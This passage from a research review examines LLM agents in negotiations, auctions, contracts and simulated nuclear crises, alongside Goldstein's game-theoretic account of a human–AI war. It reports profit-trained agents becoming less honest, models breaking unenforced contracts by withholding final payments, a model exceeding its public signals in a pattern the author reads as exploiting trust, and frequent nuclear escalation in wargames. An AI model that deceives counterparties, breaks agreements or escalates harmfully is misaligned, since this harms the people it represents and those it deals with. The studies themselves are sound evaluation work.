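An agent that always agrees will look good in a test where every deal is worth making. Bergemann and colleagues avoided this by drawing buyers' and sellers' values from overlapping ranges, so that about 35 per cent of the pairs they generated had nothing to gain from trading. Each of five models released by 2025 played both roles against every model, including itself, over 600 product listings, which produced 15,000 negotiations of up to ten rounds.

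OpenAI's o3 did best. When a deal was worthwhile, it got 47 per cent of the gain as a buyer and 77 per cent as a seller, and it closed at least 95 per cent of its deals in both roles. As a seller, it opened at three times its cost, while the others opened at about twice theirs, and then conceded quickly enough to close. Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest as a buyer and got only 24 per cent of the gain. Its concessions did not make agreement more likely, since it also closed the fewest deals, 86 per cent.

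The high deal rates are not evidence of equilibrium play. For every listing taken from Craigslist, the researchers assumed that the product's highest past price was twice its lowest. With the ranges they used for such a product, the Myerson–Satterthwaite argument implies that rational agents could complete at most 89 per cent of worthwhile trades under any voluntary procedure. Most of the models exceeded that figure. The comparison is rough because listings from Amazon had other price ranges, but it suggests that at least some models did not fully exploit their private information.

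When no deal was worthwhile, the models usually walked away. Sellers agreed to a loss in at most 2.3 per cent of these cases on average, but the rate depended heavily on the opponent. GPT-4.1 sold at a loss 11.5 per cent of the time when o3 was the buyer. A firm that tests its agent only against easier opponents would miss this weakness.

### What more information does

If private information causes bargaining failures, revealing it should reduce them. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) tested this with ten models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7, the newest in any of these studies. It compared exact information about the other side with coarser hints, such as a ranking of its preferences or just the fact that a deal is possible.

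In one game, a buyer and a seller bargain over a single good, and the last message can only accept or refuse. With two messages and full information, the first side makes the only offer, so in equilibrium it takes nearly all the gain. GPT-5.1 came very close to this equilibrium, with its sellers getting 97.3 per cent of the gain when they made the offer and 0.4 per cent when they received it. GPT-6 Sol's deals were almost as one-sided, scoring 0.06 on a scale where an equal split scores 1.

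With six messages, the side that starts also makes the last offer, so it should still take nearly everything. Grok 4.7 came closest to this prediction, with sellers getting 98.7 per cent when they started and 17.4 per cent when they did not. GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 moved towards equal division, scoring 0.83 and 0.92. The data cannot show whether they failed to reason back from the last offer or preferred a fairer result. Either way, a model that appears to bargain as theory predicts in a short game can appear to favour fairness in a longer one.

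Full information also caused failures. In a one-shot auction with three buyers and three sellers, each agent names one price, and the auction matches the highest bid with the lowest asking price, the second highest with the second lowest, and so on. The table shows the percentage of the possible gain that the models realised.

| Model | Knew only the ranking of values and costs | Knew every value and cost |
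|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 98.9 | 91.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6 | 64.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 97.4 | 62.1 |

The bids and asking prices still paired buyers and sellers who could gain from trading, but many pairs failed to trade because the seller asked for more than the buyer offered. The agents miscoordinated, as players can in Nash's demand game. Each could see how much there was to gain and tried to claim more of it without knowing how much the other would claim. All six combinations of different models that the researchers tested also did worse in the auction with full information.

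Telling the agents exactly how much each of them valued the goods helped more when good deals were hard to find. With two types of goods, this information reduced GPT-6 Sol's joint gains from 98 to 91 per cent of the maximum but raised Claude Sonnet 5's from 72 to 86 per cent. With ten types, it increased joint gains for nine of the ten models. In another test, a mediator received the exact values and proposed the deal with the highest total gain, which the agents could accept or refuse. This produced nearly the best possible result. A platform could therefore use detailed information to find deals without showing it to the negotiators.

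### Training for profit

Miceli-Barone and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task repeatedly and training strengthens the behaviour that earns the most reward, in this case the agent's own profit. A trained buyer moved the price in its favour by about 45 per cent of the available gain, and a trained seller by 35 or 47 per cent, depending on the training method. In one version, the trained seller's average price was above the buyer's limit, so the untrained buyer lost money on its deals.

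On the four-point scale, honesty fell by 0.35 points for trained buyers and by up to 0.72 for trained sellers, although no part of the reward was for deception. Honesty also fell for both when the goods were in much higher price ranges. Without messages, the trained buyer's advantage almost vanished, which suggests that it depended on what the buyer said. A trained seller that could not send messages kept its higher price but closed only 2.5 per cent of its deals, compared with 63 per cent when it could.

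Training agents for profit made them tougher opponents for untrained ones. But when the researchers trained one model this way to play both roles against itself, it favoured the seller and closed fewer deals, and joint gains fell by up to 14 per cent of the available total.

Bergemann and colleagues got a different result from similar training. They first taught two Qwen3 models to imitate negotiations by DeepSeek-R1, which roughly doubled the models' share of the gain. But when the larger model was selling to GPT-4.1, it now closed only 49 per cent of worthwhile deals, down from 97 per cent. Reinforcement learning against GPT-4.1 then raised the deal rate to 99 per cent but removed most of the improvement in its share.

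The reward helps explain this reversal. An agent's profit score was zero whether it walked away or accepted a loss, so any deal was worth trying. After this training, the smaller model sold at a loss to o3-mini in 6.5 per cent of the cases where it should have walked away, up from 0.25 per cent after imitation alone. The opponents may also matter, since pressure works well against an untrained 8B model and GPT-4.1 is probably harder to pressure.

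Neither study compared its trained agents with a calculated equilibrium. The studies do show that making money is an incomplete training goal, because the result depends on how the reward treats walking away and on whom the agent practises against. The agent's honesty can also fall unless the developer measures and rewards it.

### Keeping the deal afterwards

Most bargaining tests stop once the agents agree. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) also tested what agents did after agreeing. A customer and a supplier negotiated a catering contract in ordinary language, then made payments and deliveries over eleven simulated weeks in which prices could change and food could spoil. Only the supplier saw its costs and stock, and no court enforced the contract.

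Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol agreed in 159 of 162 negotiations. About 15 per cent of the contracts left at least one side no better off than it would have been without a deal. In one highly unpredictable setting, only three of the nine pairings of models produced contracts that benefited both sides on average, and a simple rule of conceding gradually did better. The models rarely included terms for what would happen if a delivery fell short.

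The researchers then gave the models ready-made contracts and a partner that honoured them unless the model broke them first. The models broke the contract in 16 to 90 per cent of games, depending on the model and role. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 90 per cent of its games as the customer, usually by withholding the last payment after it had received everything. Making the contracts easier to fulfil did not help.

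The theory of unenforced agreements predicts this, because a partner that can only retaliate later cannot enforce the last payment. The prompts had told the models only to maximise their own payoff. Also telling them not to break the contract first, or that the parties would deal with each other again, cut the rate to between 2.8 and 13.1 per cent. It also reduced the models' profits, since much of their advantage had come from breaking contracts.

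### Agents trading for real people

There is little evidence from outside simulations. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents bought and sold the belongings of 69 employees, who each had a budget of $100. An AI model interviewed the employees about their prices and wishes, and the agents then traded for a week without consulting the employees. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the goods.

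Anthropic also ran three parallel markets whose deals it never carried out. In two of them, it randomly assigned each person an agent running either Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer; the median price was $12. One broken folding bicycle sold for $65 with Opus and $38 with Haiku.

The owners did not seem to notice, rating deals by the two models as almost equally fair (4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides). Of the 28 people who had each model once in the mixed markets, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku, a difference that could be due to chance. Customer satisfaction is a poor test of a negotiating agent if owners cannot see when a weaker agent loses them money.

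Owners who asked for aggressive bargaining did not get significantly better prices after Anthropic adjusted for their higher asking prices. This appears to conflict with the large effect of prompted patience in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, and with a competition it cites, where results from 182,812 negotiations suggested that prompt strategy was a central factor. A general request to be tough may have less effect than a specific instruction about delay. The participants were also colleagues trading cheap items, and the sample was too small to rule out a modest effect.

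### Faults that spoil these tests

- Self-play confuses a strong buyer with a weak seller. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max gave buyers 91 per cent of the gain when it bargained against itself, which could suggest a formidable buyer. Against top models from OpenAI and Google, it kept only 27 per cent as a seller, so much of the buyer's success came from a soft opponent. All the zero-shot results in *Used Car Salesbots?* use self-play. Scripted opponents and mixed pairs would show which findings survive.

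- Judges disagree. GPT-5.2 rated its own negotiations along with the others. A second judge, GLM 5.2, ranked the experiments almost identically but called more statements outright lies and disagreed about which model was most honest. The human check covered only 20 trials, rated by one of the researchers. The finding that training reduced honesty held under both judges, and it is safer than any single score.

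- Personas and advice can change the goal. In the rice example, the buyer's prompt described someone "willing to pay a bit for convenience", and the seller's described a vendor content with a modest profit. Such lines could make an agent concede for reasons unrelated to information. The prompts in the study by Bergemann and colleagues recommended aggressive opening offers, so its results partly measure how well each model followed that advice. A tester should repeat the experiment with the persona and the advice removed.

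- A single score can reward the wrong behaviour. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) reports that averaging each deal's share of the gain ranks models differently from adding up the money. The agents that won most per deal also sometimes held out until talks collapsed. Reports should give the deal rate, the division of the gain and the number of loss-making deals separately.

- One-to-one tests miss competition. de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues (2026), in *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us*, put nine purpose-built negotiating programs into a simulated freight market. A program trained only in isolated negotiations found a customer 62 per cent of the time in a balanced market, but only 16 per cent when customers were scarce and rivals were competing for them.

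- Technical limits can look like bad bargaining. In the same freight market, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model found a partner only 2.5 per cent of the time because it kept exceeding a 90-second time limit on the researchers' single-processor workstation. Language models of up to 72 billion parameters lost 32 of 36 comparisons with the two best purpose-built programs and won none, but that does not show how the largest models would do.

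## Predicting escalation and testing language models for it

Once a fight has begun, the two sides can still limit how much they destroy. In the compute dispute, A and B might fight only in court, or they might sabotage each other's hardware until little is left to win.

### Limited and total war

Goldstein treats the choice between limited and total war as a Stag Hunt. In this game, both sides do best if both hold back, but a side that holds back alone does worst. The table shows his payoffs, multiplied by 100 to turn them into units.

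| | B holds back | B fights all out |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 40, 40 | 0, 30 |
| **A fights all out** | 30, 0 | 10, 10 |

Each side does best by matching the other, so both holding back and both fighting all out are equilibria. Let q be the probability that B holds back. A expects 40q units from holding back and 30q + 10(1 − q) = 10 + 20q from fighting all out, so A does better by holding back only if q is more than one half. If attacking a restrained rival gave A 38 units instead of 30, A would need to be 83 per cent sure that B would hold back.

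Promises of restraint are of limited help, because a side that plans to fight all out also wants the other side to believe its promise. It gets 30 units if its rival holds back and only 10 if the rival does not.

Each side therefore needs some other reason to expect restraint. Goldstein adopts Schelling's idea that wars stop at conspicuous boundaries, such as a coastline or the first use of gas or nuclear weapons. In the Korean War, for example, China and the United States kept the fighting out of each other's territory. A boundary works if each side expects the other to recognise it, and works better if each side could also answer a breach in kind, for example by attacking the other's cities after an attack on its own.

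### Whether humans and AI systems would share stopping points

Goldstein argues that many of these boundaries would be missing from a war between humans and AI systems. AI systems may have no civilians, cities or territory that people could threaten in return. Their data centres may be in human cities, so people might be unable to attack them without killing other people. Distinctions between kinds of weapon may also matter less, since biological weapons cannot infect software. He fears that such a war would escalate towards total war even if both sides wanted to limit it.

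The Stag Hunt requires less symmetry than this. Each side has to expect the other to stop and has to lose something by going further, but the losses can be of different kinds. An AI system that wants to keep running could lose hardware, electricity or copies of itself, and people can count data centres as easily as cities. Goldstein relies on this in one of his remedies, which adapts the physicist Leo Szilard's 1955 proposal to publish "price lists" for attacks and would match each human city to a computing cluster. He also suggests separating civilian from military AI systems, or giving AI systems a territory such as Antarctica. A territory would create a visible border, but it could also make the AI systems stronger and cause a new dispute over shifting power.

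His point about precedent is harder to answer. AI systems trained on human writing would have information about where human wars have stopped, but no earlier war would show whether they or their opponents would stop there too. People would also have little time to notice that the other side had stopped if decisions were made in milliseconds.

The argument is weaker for two AI agents that act for firms. A and B both have data centres, customers and code, so each could respond to an attack with a similar one.

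Missing stopping points also do not clearly make war more likely, although Goldstein lists them among its causes. If A and B expect any fight to be total, a fight is worth 10 units to each instead of 40, and the bargaining range for A's share widens from 40–60 to 10–90. A would also have less reason to gamble on a low offer. In Baliga and Sjöström's model of seizures, however, the prospect of a more damaging war can tempt both sides to seize more.

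### Early simulations and comparisons with people

Researchers study escalation by asking language models to play states in a crisis. Two studies from 2024 established this approach. In one, Rivera and co-authors tested five models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, in simulations with cyberattacks and invasions. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), all five escalated at first, sometimes suddenly. Peaceful actions were more common than escalation, but most of the models occasionally chose violent or nuclear actions.

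Lamparth and co-authors compared language models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and changes to the scenario altered the models' choices. These models are several generations old.

A newer comparison with people found more cooperative reasoning. Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, gave six models the briefings and options that groups of students had received in four crisis exercises at American universities. In the first round, the models chose the same action as the students 25 to 54 per cent of the time. In the second, they did so 16 to 33 per cent of the time, about what random choice among three to six options would produce. Models and students both chose more severe actions in the second round, though the models justified theirs mainly by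 appealing to stability and coordination. The students made only 108 choices, and a second group of students might have disagreed with the first just as often.

### Payne's nuclear crisis games

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each model played each of the others six times and itself once.

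On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and chose a public signal and an action, which did not have to match. It had 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. The simulation scored these options from −95 to 1,000 but showed the models only descriptions of them. Both sides moved at the same time and saw each other's signals only afterward. A signal could therefore affect a model's reputation but not warn its opponent about the current turn.

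GPT-5.2's actions were within 50 points of its signals 75 per cent of the time, Claude's 72 per cent and Gemini's 50 per cent. Claude's low-level actions matched its signals 84 per cent of the time, but 70 per cent of its mid-level actions and 60 per cent of its high-level ones went further than it had signalled. Payne interprets this as a strategy of building trust and then exploiting it.

The scoring may explain part of the pattern. All the conventional options lie between 3 and 100 points, so a model that announced a diplomatic protest and then sent troops across the border could still count as keeping its word. Most of the nuclear options, by contrast, are at least 75 points apart.

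The next table gives the percentage of each model's games in which it reached a given level.

| Level reached | Claude | Gemini | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling or higher (125+) | 100 | 100 | 93 |
| Limited nuclear use or higher (450+) | 86 | 79 | 64 |
| Strategic nuclear threat or higher (850+) | 64 | 29 | 36 |
| Full nuclear war (1,000) | 0 | 7 | 14 |
| Full nuclear war by deliberate choice | 0 | 7 | 0 |

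The second row overstates nuclear use because it includes threats scored at 850 and 950, in which nobody fires a weapon. At least one side reached 450 in 95 per cent of games. Payne calls this tactical nuclear use, whereas *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure*, King's College London's announcement of the study, calls it threatening nuclear strikes.

Random accidents also affect the figures. Whenever a model chose a nuclear-level action, the simulation had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of moving it up by one to three options, and notified only the affected side. Accidents caused both of GPT-5.2's full nuclear wars. In one game it had chosen a final warning (950), and in the other a campaign of tactical strikes (725). Payne presents the second attack as a case of GPT-5.2 exploiting its reputation for restraint, but GPT-5.2 had also signalled 725 that turn, so its action differed from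 its signal only because of the accident. Only Gemini chose full nuclear war deliberately, once, on turn 4. Accidents may also have raised some of the counts at lower levels.

### The reversal under deadlines

Nine games had no deadline apart from a 40-turn limit. The other twelve had limits of 12 to 20 turns, and whoever held more territory at the end won. The table shows wins and losses, excluding games in which a model played itself.

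| | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude** | 6–0 | 2–4 |
| **GPT-5.2** | 0–4 | 6–2 |
| **Gemini** | 1–3 | 3–5 |

GPT-5.2 escalated much further under a deadline. Its median highest action rose from 175, the score for moving tactical nuclear weapons forward, to 900. It reached 450 or higher in 17 per cent of games without a deadline and in every game with one. On the last turn of one game, it wrote that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". Opponents that had come to predict restraint did not anticipate the escalation. Gemini, for instance, predicted a conventional mobilisation on the turn when GPT-5.2 chose its campaign of tactical strikes.

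Eight of the 30 options were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture to surrender, and no model chose any of them in any game. The models' most conciliatory choice was to return all forces to their starting positions, which accounted for 6.9 per cent of actions. Threats seldom made opponents retreat. Payne counted 285 conditional threats, and opponents de-escalated after 27 per cent of them.

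### What the rules rewarded

With only 21 games, some of these results could be due to chance. If deadlines made no difference, GPT-5.2's wins would still split at least this unevenly about 6 per cent of the time. The change in how far it escalated is much less likely to be due to chance.

Payne also acknowledges that each deadline was tied to a particular scenario and never varied on its own. Two of the four deadline scenarios had prompts that pushed the models towards nuclear weapons. In one, the models read that success required "decisive nuclear action", and in the other that in the face of national annihilation "all options must be considered". But these prompts cannot explain the whole reversal, because GPT-5.2 also won all four of its games in the other two scenarios, a race for minerals and a military standoff, and reached at least 450 in every game.

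The roles also contributed, because the script for State Beta described its leader as unpredictable, cunning and prone to dramatic gestures. When Gemini wrote in that role that its reputation for unpredictability was a tool, it was partly following the script. Payne replies that every model played both states and their styles still differed. This is good evidence that the models differ, but it does not show how aggressive any of them would have been without the script.

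The scoring matters most for interpreting the lack of concessions. After each turn, territory moved towards the side that had chosen the higher option, in proportion to the gap between the two choices, and a side that got 5 points ahead won. A game could also end in surrender, in mutual nuclear war or when time ran out, but the two sides could not agree on a division to end it. A concession therefore lost ground and gained nothing in return. The gravest threats also earned full territorial credit only once one side had reached 450, which gave both sides a reason to go that high.

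Under these rules, a player trying to win has little reason to concede, so the results are weak evidence about what the same models would do in the compute dispute, where both sides gain by settling.

### Equilibrium reasoning, imitation or the pull of the game

The models wrote about credibility, windows of opportunity and rungs on an escalation ladder. They may have worked out good strategies, or they may have imitated the large literature that uses these terms. Payne's prompts also mentioned escalation control and action rungs.

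The models' play does not look like full equilibrium reasoning. They knew about the 40-turn limit, so an agent that reasoned backwards from the last turn would have treated the games without a deadline much like the others. It would also have had no reason to wait, yet half of the deadline games ended within two turns of the deadline. GPT-5.2 seems to have responded to the last turn mainly when it was losing and that turn was close. That is a sensible response to the rules, but Payne did not calculate an equilibrium to compare it with.

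*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) tested the effect of knowing when a game must end separately from other factors. Every game could last at most ten periods, but only some agents knew this. In each period, two agents chose whether to attack or do nothing, and any attack ended the game. The prompt ranked the outcomes as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Four models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google played 320 games, 80 in each of four versions.

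When the agents did not know the game's length, 65 per cent of games ended in an attack. When they knew it, every game did, and three quarters of the attacks came in the first period. Anthropic's Sonnet went from no attacks to an attack in every game. With three agents instead of two and an unknown length, 81 per cent of games ended in an attack.

This is much better evidence than Payne's that a known ending changes what models do. In their written reasoning, the models often used the textbook argument of working backwards from period ten. But that argument does not strictly follow from the prompt, which ranked the outcomes without giving numbers. Suppose each period is worth 4 to an agent that attacks alone, 3 to each if both hold back, 2 to each if both attack, and 1 to an agent that holds back while the other attacks, and that payoffs are summed across periods. If both will attack in period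 ten, an agent that holds back in period nine gets 3 + 2 = 5. Attacking a peaceful opponent in period nine yields only 4, because the game then ends. With these numbers, peace until the last period is an equilibrium. Gemini still concluded that attacking from the start was the only equilibrium strategy, which suggests that it recognised a familiar exercise and gave the standard answer.

Another version let the agents send public messages, and attacks fell to 42.5 per cent of games. The whole reduction came in the first period, before either agent could have read a message. Apparently, knowing they could talk made the models less likely to attack, regardless of what they later said.

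League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, ran a wargame in which AI players led two nuclear-armed states in a border dispute. They conclude that nobody yet knows where AI escalation comes from.

### Changing the wording, the country or the language

A model with a stable tendency to escalate should give much the same answer when a researcher repeats the question. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models about 151 scenarios written by experts. They varied the framing and the country the model advised, and ran each prompt five times with the options in random order, which produced about 380,000 answers.

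A model gave the same answer in all five runs on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts, ranging from 25 per cent for DeepSeek to 72 per cent for Gemini. On 24 per cent of these prompts, a model chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others. A single run is therefore weak evidence of how a model behaves. A consistent model is also not necessarily a restrained one. Gemini was the most consistent model and chose nuclear use most often, though in only 1.9 per cent of its answers.

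The rate of nuclear threats and nuclear use depended heavily on which country the models advised. Averaged over the models, it was 31 per cent for North Korea and 10 per cent for the United States. Jensen and colleagues caution that some of this gap may reflect real differences in doctrine. Telling the models that the state's survival was at stake and mentioning a strategic nuclear strike had a smaller effect, significantly raising the rate for three of the eight models, by 4 to 8 percentage points.

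Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, changed the language of the prompt. A model advised the only nuclear power in a ten-round contest and made a decision only in the last round. Launching a nuclear attack guaranteed victory, and the opponent could not retaliate. The table gives the percentage of 30 runs in which a model launched the attack.

| Model and situation | English | Japanese |
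|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, losing | 97 | 90 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, level | 93 | 17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, already winning | 40 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, losing | 90 | 43 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1, already winning | 53 | 13 |
| GPT-5.2, already winning | 100 | 97 |

Five of the nine models launched in most runs in every language, so Japanese reduced launches only for models that did not always launch in English.

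Touchent also told Claude Sonnet which language to reason in. With an English prompt in the already-winning situation, Sonnet launched in 93 per cent of runs when told to reason in English and in 37 per cent when told to reason in Japanese. Both sets of runs used the same English description of the crisis, so a faulty translation cannot explain the gap. Without either instruction, Sonnet had launched in 40 per cent of runs, so adding one sentence asking for English reasoning more than doubled the rate.

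Touchent suggests that Japanese writing associates nuclear weapons more closely with their victims. That may be part of the explanation, and Sonnet's reasoning in Japanese did mention moral costs that the prompt had left out. However, when Sonnet was already winning, a French prompt also reduced its launches to zero.

GPT-5.2 took part in all three nuclear studies, with very different results. It never deliberately chose full nuclear war in Payne's games. In the benchmark, like every other model, it chose nuclear use in fewer than 2 per cent of its escalation answers. In Touchent's contest, it launched in 93 to 100 per cent of runs. Touchent's prompt described an academic game and a leadership that expected a win, and it did not mention civilians. How a researcher sets up the decision can evidently matter more than which model makes it.

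Newer models are still sensitive to details. In *I gave five AIs the nuclear button*, Fitoussi (2026) asked models whether to destroy a missile battery that was about to kill 1,000 of their own civilians, when the strike would kill 1,000 enemy civilians. Claude Sonnet 5.5 ordered the strike in 0 of 32 runs when the enemy civilians were American, 13 when they were French, 21 when they came from a fictional country and 27 when they were Chinese. The pattern was weaker in Claude Haiku 5.5 and did not appear in Claude Opus 5.5. This was an informal experiment with one scenario, but it shows that models from the same company and generation can behave differently.

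### Which predictions these simulations can test

The simulations bear most directly on the prediction that cooperation breaks down when both sides know which round is the last. Chupilkin's results support it, though the models may have been repeating textbook answers, and Payne's are broadly consistent with it. Payne's games also offer some support for the theory of reputation, because opponents discounted GPT-5.2's threats when it had repeatedly failed to act on earlier ones. The games do not test costly signals, because players could send or abandon a signal without penalty.

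The evidence on limited war is suggestive. The models Payne tested treated the first use of nuclear weapons as a distinct boundary and nearly always stopped short of full nuclear war. They recognised human stopping points, but stopped at a higher level of escalation than people have since 1945. When two copies of GPT-5.2 played each other, neither went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns, but two copies of Claude crossed the nuclear threshold on turn 4. A Stag Hunt could produce both patterns, but Payne's game was not a Stag Hunt because it gave the two sides no joint reward for restraint. Both sides were also human states with cities and armies, so the games cannot test Goldstein's claim about wars between people and AI systems.

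Payne's games mostly cannot test for commitment problems either. In the power-transition games, one side learned from the prompt that it was rising and the other that it was declining. The models then reasoned about acting before the opportunity passed, and Claude cited the warning in its instructions that the opportunity might not return. This shows that a model can follow the argument for preventive war, but not whether it would work out that argument itself when its chance of winning was actually falling.

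None of these studies tests the central prediction that private information leads to fights. A test requires a hidden type drawn with known odds, a division that the agents can accept, and a fight that destroys part of the prize. The compute dispute with a weak or strong B would be enough, since it would show whether A switches to the safe offer once the chance of a strong B passes 0.6. A tester could run the dispute with and without a deadline, reword and translate the prompt, and repeat each version many times.

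*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), in which language models played 3,604 games about Greenland, recommends having people play the same game for comparison. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, argues that wargames with language models should for now be used only to look for faults in the models, and that nobody should base policy or crisis decisions on them without an auditable case that they are safe to use.
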